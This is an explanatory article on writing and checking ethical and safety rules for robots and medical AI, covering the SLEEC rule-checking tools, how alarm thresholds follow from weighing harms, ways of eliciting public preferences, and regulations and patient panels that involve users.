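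SLEEC-TK can also check a model of the robot's design against the rules. For the design in which the home robot kept fetching ingredients after a fall, SLEEC-TK produced a sequence with five one-minute steps between the fall and the call, one more than R3 allows. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) applies the whole process, from collecting the rules to checking the design, to a dressing robot.

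### Explaining a conflict to someone who is not an engineer

Participants can use a conflict report only if they understand it. The model checker behind SLEEC-TK prints a list of event names, followed by the word "tock" for each unit of time that passes. A lawyer or a carer would struggle to tell from this which rules clash, let alone how to resolve the clash.

LEGOS-SLEEC shows the conflicting rules in their original wording, highlights the clauses that clash, and lists the events that lead to the conflict. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that people still had trouble with the first version, which did not point out typing errors, so they had to guess why a rule had failed. It also listed every measure at every moment, although a case had 25 measures on average and only a few mattered. The new version shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules,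 which reduced the number of measures shown by more than 80% in the test cases.

A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor tried both versions. All four resolved a conflict faster with the new one, by 23% to 60%. Two used the old version on the home robot and the new one on a system that monitors drivers, and the other two did the reverse, so a difference in difficulty between the cases cannot explain the whole improvement. Some of the time saved comes from the new version completing words as people type. The percentages are rough because only four people took part.

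### What language models do

Language models now help explain conflicts between rules and suggest fixes. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which gives a model the rules, the checker's output and a plain description of the system. The model describes a situation in which the conflict arises, names the rules involved and suggests two ways to change them, with reasons.

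Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested the tool on rule sets in which the researchers had planted faults. One group used it on the home robot and the other on a drone that monitors forests. They then swapped cases and worked without it. With the tool, both groups fixed all four faults, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without it, each group had fixed only two of the four when the 25 minutes ran out. Both groups used the tool first, so practice cannot explain the difference, but tiredness might. The participants found the tool's suggestions helpful, although some contained errors in the rule language.

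The test counted a fault as fixed when the checker no longer found it, so cutting the ban on calling from 4 minutes to 1 would count as a complete success. A stronger test would also include asking the people affected whether the new rule still protected what the old one was meant to protect.

Models can also supply background knowledge that the rule writers take for granted. A checker treats the names of actions as arbitrary labels, so it does not detect a conflict when one rule tells a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications and another tells it to send the user a warning. In their 2024 paper on language models, Feng and colleagues report that GPT-4 identified this contradiction. Their method, RAINCOAT, prompts a model for such relations, removes suggestions that are logically inconsistent, and gives the rest to the stakeholders to review.

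Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, which is now old. The review is still important because a wrong assumption is harder to notice in a list of background facts than in a rule. For example, if a model added the assumption that anyone who does not assent has refused, that would bring back the flaw R3′ was written to remove.

### Problems in nine case studies

Feng and colleagues ran the largest published test of rule checking, applying LEGOS-SLEEC to 233 rules from nine projects. They divided the rule writers into technical and non-technical. This table gives examples of the people affected, and its last column gives the genuine problems in their main results.

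| Project | People affected | Rule writers (non-technical + technical) | Rules | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, the home robot | Older and disabled people, carers | 2 + 2 | 39 | 4 |
| ASPEN, a forest drone | Foresters, walkers | 2 + 2 | 15 | 9 |
| AutoCar, a car that gives way to emergency vehicles | Passengers, ambulance crews | 1 + 1 | 19 | 15 |
| BSN, wearable health sensors | Patients | 2 + 2 | 29 | 3 |
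| DressAssist, a dressing robot | People who need help dressing | 4 + 1 | 31 | 2 |
| CSI-Cobot, a factory robot | Factory workers | 2 + 1 | 20 | 8 |
| DAISY, a triage system | Emergency patients, nurses | 3 + 1 | 26 | 7 |
| DPA, a checker for data agreements | People whose data a company holds | 1 + 1 | 26 | 4 |
| SafeSCAD, a driver monitor | Drivers | 2 + 1 | 28 | 16 |

The tool found several dozen problems, but the exact number is unclear. The last column adds up to 68, the paper's abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov and colleagues later gave 40 for what appears to be the same set of rules.

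Of the 68 problems, 38 were insufficiencies (gaps in what the rules prevented), 20 were situational conflicts, eight were redundancies and two were over-restrictions. The most common repair was to add a rule. The tool also raised six concerns that the rule writers dismissed as spurious.

The tool found conflicts that the writers had missed when they reviewed the rules by hand. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and arose in very specific circumstances, which is why people overlook them. The analysis took less than a minute for each project. The writers said that using the tool from the start would have saved them at least 10 hours of meetings. Some of those hours may have been useful, though, because a meeting can be where a lawyer and an engineer discover that they mean different things by "consent".

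### Who wrote the rules

Calinescu and colleagues recommend that the rules be written by a representative group that includes users, ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers and regulators. But in the nine case studies, an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote them, all co-authors of the paper. Kolyakov and colleagues list a doctor in place of one engineer, but no patients, drivers or residents.

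Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their results, and they kept the people who wrote the rules apart from those who built the tool. That is a sensible precaution for testing software, but it does not show what users would have written. In these papers, "non-technical stakeholders" mostly means professionals who are not engineers.

The Normative Requirements Repository publishes the rules before and after checking, and gives more detail about some of the people who wrote them. Its entry for the factory robot, *CSI Cobot (Confident Safety Integration for Collaborative Robots)*, lists four contributors, one more than the paper counts. Their fields are computer science, social and moral psychology, moral psychology and law, and engineering. None is identified as a factory worker. The project had support from end users, but in industry "end users" can mean the companies that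 buy robots.

The Normative Requirements Repository shows that these experts thought seriously about workers. Their rules require the robot to use sounds and lights to make people aware of it, stop immediately when a person asks, and check that someone is all right after a collision. A worker might still have asked how to hear the robot while wearing ear defenders, or how to tell it to stop while holding a heavy part with both hands.

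The same is true of the home robot. Prospective users and carers in Barcelona helped choose its two jobs, but the Normative Requirements Repository lists a computer scientist as the author of the rule about falls. Users therefore helped decide whether the robot should call for help, but there is no sign that they helped decide what should happen when someone refuses. Participants in the experiments with the newer tools were also mainly professionals.

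These case studies show that people without programming training can write and correct formal rules, but they are not evidence that the method gives users a say. A facilitator could help users take part without learning the rule language by turning each conflict the checker finds into a question, such as "You have fallen and told the robot not to call anyone. A minute later the smoke alarm goes off. What should it do?" The group could act out the scene with each possible repair before choosing one.

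### Gaps that a checker cannot find

A checker can test for an unwanted outcome only if somebody has thought of it. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules.

The earlier rules for the home robot show how easily a gap can survive checking. After a conflict involving the rule about falls, the writers replaced it with three new ones in the Normative Requirements Repository. The robot must ask whether to call for help, and if the person does not assent, it must neither call emergency services nor tell the carer. None of the new rules requires the robot to call if the person says yes, so it could ignore an injured person's request for an ambulance without breaking a rule.

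The writers had included a related concern, that the robot might fail to call for help when a person on the floor was busy and at high risk, but they removed it as spurious. The remaining checks cover whether the robot can call for help for someone on the floor, but not whether it must. The new rules also apply a person's refusal to calls to the carer, although someone who does not want an ambulance may still want their daughter to know they have fallen.

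The new ban on calling has no time limit. In Feng and colleagues' notation a missing time limit means zero, so the ban seems to last only for the instant in which the robot asks, though most readers would probably take it to be permanent. Getir Yaman and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by requiring a time limit for every ban. Hearing the rule read aloud would not show participants the difference, so they also need to see examples of what the rule allows.

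Even a complete set of rules depends on the robot's sensors. In the language, a measure always returns an immediate answer, but a person who has just fallen may need half a minute to reply. Getir Yaman and colleagues note that a robot may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Parkinson's disease can make a person's face less expressive, so the robot may miss some users' distress and fail to apply the rule meant to protect them.

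The test of responsiveness in R3′ can go wrong in two ways. If the robot misses a quiet "no", it will treat the person as unresponsive and call an ambulance they did not want. If it mistakes a voice on the television for a reply, it may treat an unconscious person as someone who has refused, and then no rule requires the robot to call. The second error is more dangerous. The checker cannot detect either error, because it treats the measures as correct.

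Nor does R3′ distinguish a considered refusal from the clear "no" of someone confused by a blow to the head.

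## Setting thresholds and settling conflicts between groups

A resident, her daughter and a night nurse may each want a robot to wait a different length of time after a fall before calling for help, and a rule checker cannot choose between those times. The team first has to find out what the three people disagree about, because evidence can settle some disagreements but not others. The examples in this table concern a hospital program that alerts nurses when a patient may be getting worse.

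| People disagree about | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Nurses think most alarms are false, and the developers think few are. | Count the false alarms. |
| How bad different harms are | One patient would put up with 20 needless checks to avoid one missed emergency, and another with only five. | Ask people what they would trade, and calculate the threshold from their answers. |
| Who bears the harms | More alarms protect patients but cost nurses their breaks. | Spread the burden, for example by adding staff, or give those who bear it more say. |
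| Who should decide | Developers want to block the program for patients outside its intended group, and doctors want to judge for themselves. | Agree who has the authority before discussing the setting. |

Clinicians and AI experts interviewed by Mingels and colleagues disagreed over who should decide whether a program applies to a patient. The experts thought it safest for the software to block predictions outside its scope. The clinicians were divided, and one pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 80, so a doctor should decide.

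A disagreement over facts can look like one over values. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a side effect, assumed to be as bad as a heart attack, in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, it is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% it lowers that risk by 1 percentage point, which only offsets the side effect. If it prevents one in five, the threshold falls to 5%. Two doctors who argue for thresholds of 10% and 5% may therefore have the same values and disagree only about how well the drug works, which a trial could settle.

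### Deriving the alarm threshold

An operating threshold is the risk score above which a program raises an alarm. It depends on the harm from a false alarm, C_fp (for "false positive"), and the harm from a miss, C_fn (for "false negative"). C_fn is the extra harm a patient suffers because nobody came in time, so it is small if treatment makes little difference.

Suppose the program estimates that a patient will deteriorate with probability p. An alarm would be false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Silence would be a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_fn. The program should raise the alarm when silence has the higher expected cost:

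p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

This rearranges to:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The threshold depends only on how bad people judge a miss to be relative to a false alarm. If they judge a miss to be 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At 19 times as bad it is 5%, and at 49 times it is 2%.

The calculation also works backwards, so every threshold already in use implies a judgement about harms, even if nobody made it deliberately. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were at least 20%, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The program that predicts depression after childbirth recommends referral above 30%, which implies that a missed case is only about 2.3 times as bad as a needless referral. A mother who fears losing her child to social services might agree,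 but one who has had severe depression might want a much lower threshold.

Some developers choose the threshold that scores best on a statistical measure. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object that this ignores the actual harms. One such measure, the Youden index, gives equal importance to detecting people who have a disease and clearing people who do not, which is almost never appropriate in medicine.

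Van Calster and colleagues' main example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps doctors choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, but discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that missing a malignant tumour is 19 times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, while a 40% threshold implies that it is only 1.5 times as bad. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that patients' preferences can also affect this weighting, but the range came from clinicians, not from women facing the operation.

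The formula works only if the program's probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues describe a model whose predictions are ten times too low. A man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and decide against a biopsy, although there was nothing wrong with his threshold.

### Why a more sensitive alarm can help fewer patients

The formula also assumes that someone responds to every alarm, but staff who hear many false alarms begin to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate.

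| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 45 | 38 |
| False alarms | 300 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that staff answer | 75% | 95% |
| Deteriorating patients helped | about 34 | about 36 |

If staff answered every alarm, the low threshold would help seven more patients but cause 200 more false alarms, or about 29 for each extra patient. People who think a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the low threshold, while those who think it is 9 or 19 times as bad would choose the high one. But at the actual response rates, the high threshold helps more patients and disturbs fewer people, so everyone should prefer it. Staff would have to answer just over 80% of the low threshold's alarms for it to help as many patients as the high one.

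This result depends on staff ignoring true and false alarms equally often. If nurses glance at the monitor first and ignore mostly false alarms, the low threshold could still be better. The hospital therefore needs to measure how often staff respond to true alarms in particular.

The figures in such a calculation have to come from different places:

- Patients know how bad a needless check is for them, whether it means waking at three in the morning or having a painful test. They can also say how much they would put up with to avoid a missed emergency.
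- Staff know what a false alarm takes them away from, and what they could do for a patient after a true one.
- Hospital records show how many patients deteriorate, how many of them each threshold catches, and how often staff respond. Staff may not know their own response rate, or may not want to admit it.

Clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues asked for error rates at the thresholds they would use, because they could not tell from an overall accuracy score when a prediction was "good enough" to act on. The researchers recommend that developers and clinicians define "good enough" together at the start.

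People do not always have to agree on an exact weight. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. Net benefit is the share of patients whom the model correctly flags, minus the share whom it wrongly flags multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies this to 569 samples, with thresholds from 5% to 30% for referring a sample to an expert or for further tests. Over most of that range, the model did better than referring every sample or none. Two people might therefore both accept the model even if one thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless referral and the other thinks it is three times as bad, though they would want different thresholds.

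### Finding out what people would trade

Someone has to list the possible harms before people can weigh them against each other, and deliberative workshops are well suited to this. In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people about robots that coach users in wellbeing exercises. Six were visitors to a science festival, 12 were attending a conference for women in computer science, and four were researchers in the history and philosophy of science. Each person filled in a worksheet on six ethical issues and then discussed them with the research team, as a group in two of the three workshops. Participants worried more about emotional than physical safety. For example, a lonely user might become attached to a robot that cannot return the affection, or tell it too much. The worksheet asked about both kinds of safety, so its questions alone do not explain the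 difference. But the workshops did not measure how much weight people gave to each harm, and all three took place at university events.

A discrete-choice survey can supply the weights. People choose between options that differ in several ways at once, so they cannot simply say that everything is important. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes how researchers in Denmark chose the features for such a survey. They combined the results of two focus groups of five or six people with earlier literature to arrive at six features: the type of decision, the level of explanation, accuracy, responsibility for the final decision, the possibility of discrimination, and the severity of the disease. The choice of features matters because a survey cannot measure the weight of any it leaves out.

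Researchers then estimate a weight w for each feature. A common model of the choice between options A and B is:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here P(A) is the probability that a person chooses A, and A₁ is the value of the first feature in option A. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature people would trade for another. If a survey about hospital alarms gave a weight of −0.57 to each missed patient and −0.03 to each false alarm, a miss would count as much as 19 false alarms, and the threshold would be 5%.

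Surveys give people little time to learn about a subject. In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the population hears expert witnesses, discusses the evidence for several days and then votes. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, with 18 members each. The jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully, system B matched the expert and gave partial explanations, and system C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

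| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

One juror compared the kidney decision to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors valued explanations more in the job and criminal justice scenarios, because explanations could help people improve their prospects and help others spot bias.

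The juries also show why asking people to make a trade-off is better than asking them what is important. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for an individual to receive an explanation, but only three chose a system that gave one. However, the organisers had fixed the accuracy of each system to make the choice clear, so the votes do not show what jurors would choose if an explanation reduced accuracy only slightly. For job applicants, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B, so a single jury might have given a misleading impression of public opinion.

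Juries are best suited to rules that have to be the same for everyone. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* found that both online and in-person jurors considered how their recommendations would affect the health service's budget and different groups of people. Jurors who weigh these effects may recommend a rule they would not choose for themselves as patients. The question put to a jury can also allow it to reject the technology. According to *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, an Australian jury in 2023 considered under what circumstances, "if any", the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

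### A preference model for kidney exchange

When a system makes thousands of decisions, a jury cannot vote on each one, so some teams replace the votes with a preference model, a statistical model of what people would choose. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues built one for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). These exchanges let patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them.

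The researchers first asked 100 people which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They kept the three most popular categories: age, health-related behaviour and general health. From these they made eight imaginary patients, who were either 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then chose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs. They chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons that included that patient. The figure was 56% for the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank and 44% for the 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission.

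The matching program uses the resulting weights only to break ties between solutions that give the largest possible number of transplants. People's preferences can therefore affect who receives a kidney but cannot reduce the number of transplants. Robot designers could similarly fix the safety constraints first and let preferences decide only between actions that satisfy them all.

In simulations, the exact weights made little difference as long as they ranked the patients in the same order. But using weights instead of no priorities greatly changed the chances of being matched for patients whose blood type was hard to match in combination with their donor's. Freedman and colleagues advise against using these weights for real patients. They recruited participants through an online work platform, and think doctors, policy-makers and people in kidney exchanges would need to help set real weights.

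### When people's answers change

Critics object that people's answers are too unstable to be a basis for rules. Small changes in a question can affect how people answer. When Freedman and colleagues asked what should count, they mentioned age as an example, and participants named age more often than any other factor. The researchers acknowledge that the example probably influenced the answers.

People also sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated some of the cases. In controversial cases, participants departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time on average. In the larger study, which had 82 participants, the figure for uncontroversial cases was 1% or less.

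*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability of 6–20% among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Instability was highest in cases with many competing considerations. This measure cannot exceed 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for every answer would score somewhat less, so 20% is high. Some participants seemed to consider fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. Models that predicted participants' answers had error rates 5–16% higher for unstable participants than for stable ones.

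*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time, to separate deeply held views from passing ones. But averaging someone's answers would be a mistake if they had changed their mind for a good reason. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices does not show why the choices changed, so the team also has to ask people for their reasons.

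Another reply is that people's answers are stable where a firm rule most depends on them. When nearly everyone gives the same answer every time, a team can reasonably make it a fixed limit. When a person keeps changing their answer, the options may be about equally acceptable to them, and a setting they can easily change is more suitable. For a threshold, the team can ask the question in two ways and check whether the answers lead to different settings. In the alarm example, someone whose answer moved from 9 to 19 would still choose the high threshold.

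### Protecting people in the minority

Another objection is that averages hide minority preferences. Suppose three-quarters of patients want an alarm threshold of 2% and a quarter want 20%. The average is 6.5%, which neither group wants. A survey can also give the decision to people who will not bear its consequences. The 100 people whom Freedman and colleagues asked about patients' features were all aged 22 to 64, so none was as old as the 70-year-olds who would lose most if age counted against them.

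In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) replaces the single set of average weights with a spread of different people's preferences. The program draws from this spread each time it matches patients, so less common views sometimes determine the weights. In tests, this satisfied the group's preferences better than one fixed set. The method suits tie-breaking but not safety constraints, because nobody could rely on a robot whose limits kept changing.

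Value sensitive design, an approach that considers people's values throughout the design of a technology, includes a method called value dams and flows. The team first removes any option that even a small share of people strongly oppose (a dam), then looks for remaining options that many people like (flows). Researchers have often set the threshold for a dam at about 7–10% of participants, though there is no agreed figure.

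Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, used the method to compare eight ways of protecting wireless heart implants from tampering. A lock strong enough to stop an attacker might also keep out an emergency doctor. They interviewed 13 patients and could score the preferences of 11. The most popular option, which five patients liked and three disliked, was a wristband that blocks strangers' access to the implant and calls an ambulance in a cardiac emergency. Only three liked a device that medical staff hold against the patient's body to gain access, but nobody disliked it. At least two patients disliked each of the other seven options, so a strict dam would have left only this device.

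Denning and colleagues instead looked for a combination. If patients could choose between the wristband and the device, seven of the 11 would have an option they liked, and all would have one they did not dislike. Adding a tattooed password visible only under ultraviolet light would raise the number with an option they liked to nine. Some patients strongly objected to tattoos, and one, who was Jewish, associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps. With a combination, nobody has to accept the option they object to. But Denning and colleagues warn that several systems may be harder to use than one, and a delay in an emergency can be dangerous.

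### Ways to close a conflict

Even after a team has measured what people want, someone still has to reach a decision. There are four common ways to do this.

| Method | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A common floor, with personal settings above it | One person's setting has little effect on others | Many personal settings add up to a burden that others bear |
| A veto for the people most exposed | The harm falls mainly on a few people, and an acceptable alternative exists | People veto every option, including the safe ones |
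| A vote | Everyone must have the same rule and has a similar amount at stake | The majority imposes a harm that it does not share |
| A named decision-maker who gives reasons | Time is short, or the other methods have failed | The decision-maker listens to people and then ignores them |

Personal settings are often the easiest solution because people don't have to agree. Linder, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, asked 12 people with dementia and 14 carers about AI that helps clinicians review patients' medicines. Some wanted to know when a clinician had used AI, while others were content to rely on the health service's approval. A clinic can accommodate both preferences by telling everyone that the information is available and explaining more to those who want it. The heart-failure patients who redesigned a risk tool also wanted to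 choose how much explanation to see.

When a group needs a common default, individuals can still be allowed to opt out. In *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy*, a two-day jury of members of the public, carers and people with cancer chose an "informed opt-out", under which researchers may use anonymised data from patients who have received information about the research and have not refused.

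A decision-maker's reasons should be specific enough for others to challenge. "We considered all views" is too vague to check. If a hospital manager writes that the threshold is 5% because a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, patients can dispute that ratio and nurses can point out that the calculation leaves out alarm fatigue.

### Cameras and alerts in a care home

In this invented example, a care home with 40 residents buys a robot that checks on people at night. It has a camera and can send alerts to the two staff on duty. One resident, who has early dementia, does not want a camera in her bedroom. Her daughter wants to watch live video and wants staff alerted whenever her mother gets out of bed, because her mother has fallen twice on the way to the bathroom. Staff want fewer alerts and do not want the robot to film them at work.

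Part of the disagreement is about facts. The daughter assumes that the robot needs a camera to detect a fall, so the home tests this by having people act out 20 falls. The robot detects 19 with its camera and 18 with a sensor that measures only distances. A difference of one fall is too small to show that the camera is better, and the sensor does not produce recognisable pictures of people. The home therefore uses the sensor in bedrooms unless a resident prefers the camera.

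The mother should have a veto over the camera because she is the person it would film. Her daughter's worry is real, but a message each morning could relieve some of it. If the mother shared her room, the other resident would need a veto too. The mother might refuse the camera on Monday and accept it on Thursday. The home could keep it off until she has said yes on two different days, since filming her against her wishes is harder to undo than waiting a few days. If she can no longer understand the choice, the person with legal authority to decide for her should consider what she said earlier. That person may be the daughter, who has her own wishes about the camera.

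The daughter still needs a chance to speak, because she knows about the earlier falls. Some of the carers Linder and colleagues interviewed said health professionals had excluded them or did not value what they said. Both carers and people with dementia thought that including carers helped prevent important information from being missed.

All alerts about getting out of bed go to the same two members of staff, so each resident's setting adds to a shared workload. If every family asked for the alerts and each resident got up three times a night, staff would receive 120, or one every five minutes over a ten-hour night. If only the eight residents most likely to fall had them, there would be 24, or one every 25 minutes. The manager therefore has to decide which residents have these alerts, after hearing from residents, families and staff, and must give written reasons.

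A vote would suit a shared matter such as whether the robot may enter the lounge in the evening. Only residents should vote, because their relatives, who don't have to live with the robot, could outnumber them. If a few residents find the robot frightening, the home should look for another arrangement before holding a vote.

The home could write the main decisions as safety constraints:

- When a person is on the floor and does not respond, the robot must alert staff within one minute. Nobody may switch this off.
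- The robot must keep its camera off in a bedroom unless everyone who lives there has agreed to it.
- The robot must not send video outside the home.
- The robot must send alerts about getting out of bed only for residents on the manager's list.

The robot also needs a rule for residents who fall but can answer, such as the rule about refusals. A resident who is not on the manager's list could still fall on the way to the bathroom, and staff would find out only once she was on the floor. The manager has accepted that risk to limit the number of alerts, and the written reasons should include this.

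## Keeping users involved through approval, deployment and updates

The residents of the care home could decide whether the robot filmed in their bedrooms, but not its maximum speed or what its sensor counted as a fall. The manufacturer had fixed those limits before the robot went on sale. Laws and technical standards influence how much manufacturers must involve users in setting such limits, and whether they must listen to them again after an update.

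### What laws and standards ask for

The main texts for medical devices are the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance on human factors, the international standards IEC 62366-1 on usability and ISO 14971 on risk, and the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, including medical AI that needs an outside assessment before sale. ISO 13482 covers service robots that are not medical devices, and BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots. FUTURE-AI, the guideline behind the heart-failure patients' workshop, covers AI in health care.

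None of these texts gives users a decision over a safety constraint. They differ in what else they ask for.

| Text | Legal force | Tests with users | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Advice the FDA expects manufacturers to follow | At least 15 people from each user group | Only interviews about the test |
| IEC 62366-1 | Voluntary standard | Normally, with no fixed number of people | No general duty |
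| ISO 14971 | Voluntary standard | No separate duty | Manufacturers must consider known concerns and collect feedback |
| Medical Device Regulation | Law | No fixed number of people | Manufacturers must collect feedback after sale |
| AI Act | Law, with duties starting on different dates | No fixed number of people | Encouraged for some systems |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Voluntary standard | Safety tests of the robot, with no fixed number of people | No general duty |
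| BS 8611 | Advice | Recommended | Recommended |
| FUTURE-AI | Advice | Recommended | Recommended throughout the system's life |

Voluntary standards still matter because following a recognised standard is usually the easiest way for a manufacturer to show that it has complied with the law.

The FDA's guidance describes the most specific test. The manufacturer lists the critical tasks, meaning those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It then divides users into groups that would use the device differently, such as nurses and patients at home, and recruits at least 15 people from each. Participants use the device in realistic conditions while observers record mistakes and near mistakes. Afterwards, the participants explain what they think went wrong. If a dangerous mistake remains possible, the manufacturer has to change the design or justify leaving it as it is.

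Fifteen people are enough to reveal common mistakes, but by the sample-size formula they would miss a fault that affects one user in 20 about 46% of the time. The test also comes late in development. It can show that nurses misread an alarm limit, but nobody asks them whether the limit is right. If only doctors operate a program, the patients whose risk it predicts are not a user group and need not take part.

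ISO 14971 lets manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as they consider known stakeholder concerns. A manufacturer that has never asked patients about their concerns will know of few. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider users' training and physical condition when reducing the risk of mistakes, and to gather complaints and feedback once the device is on the market. Both texts require manufacturers to collect information from users but let them decide what to do with it.

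Under the AI Act, the hospital is a "deployer" and the patient is an "affected person". Most of the Act's duties fall on deployers and their suppliers. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and employers must inform workers before using such a system at work. Some organisations must also assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act's preamble suggests that they involve representatives of the affected groups, but the Act does not require this. The rules for high-risk AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest.

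### Bystanders and the robot standard

*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that ISO 13482:2014 cannot guarantee people's safety around robots in public spaces because it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. This matters because a pedestrian may first encounter a robot at a blind corner, without the manual or training available to its owner.

In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed the final draft of a revised edition as awaiting approval. The earlier public draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), answers the criticism only in part. Its clauses on making people aware of a robot and limiting its operating space could protect bystanders, but the 2014 edition already covered both subjects. The draft's list of main changes includes cybersecurity, robots that use lifts, and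 wearable robots, but not bystanders. The draft sets no requirements for robots that take part in road traffic.

The draft still centres on the manufacturer and the intended user. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits, so the person the robot touches has no say in the definition. A footnote tells manufacturers to check whether certain measurements, such as how fast people move towards a machine, suit the robot's intended users, especially older people and children. This check does not cover bystanders, such as a child who runs up to a delivery robot, because they are not intended users.

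Bystanders could still contribute under the draft's rules. To work out how reliable a safety function must be, manufacturers have to estimate whether a person could avoid the harm, and bystanders could point out difficulties that an engineer might overlook. A blind pedestrian may not hear a slow robot coming, and someone with a pushchair may have no room to step aside.

ISO is also preparing a separate series on robots in public areas. *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024) is an overview, not a set of requirements. Part 2, on how the robots operate, was still a working draft in November 2025. ISO registered Part 3, on how a robot anticipates risks during a journey, as a project only in May 2026. For now, pedestrians depend more on local rules, such as some cities' restrictions on delivery robots.

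### Stanford's patient panel

A hospital that buys an approved AI tool still has to decide whether and how to use it. Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system, asks a standing group of patients for advice at this stage. HEAL-AI, the Stanford laboratory that examines the ethics of proposed AI tools, describes how the group works in *Patient Partner Panel*.

The panel began in autumn 2024 with ten volunteers from the hospital's existing programme for patients and families. They differ in age, ethnicity, disability, health conditions and profession. Some had long careers in computer science, while others were learning about AI for the first time. The laboratory trained them in person in the basics of AI, invites them to related events, and pays them for their time.

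For each tool, four panel members receive a plain-English description of what it does, why its supporters think it is valuable, what they know about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff. The four then join a video call, where a moderator helps them think aloud about possible problems and what they would want done about them. Once the ethics team has drafted its report, every panel member can review it and suggest revisions.

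The panel has probably grown. HEAL-AI's page lists ten members and a group meeting every couple of months, while Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* reported 14 members and monthly meetings in April 2026. Most members still do not discuss any given tool. If only one of the 14 would spot a problem, a random group of four would include that person 29% of the time, so it helps that all members can comment on the draft.

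The panel's advice is one part of a larger assessment. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the team speaks to eight to ten people about each tool, including its developers, the clinicians who would use it, and patients. It asks patients about consent and about how to balance false alarms against missed cases, which is the balance an operating threshold sets. A group of AI ethics experts also checks the draft report. The assessment is meant to take 30 days. The final report goes to the team that proposed the tool and to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether to use it, so patients have only an advisory role.

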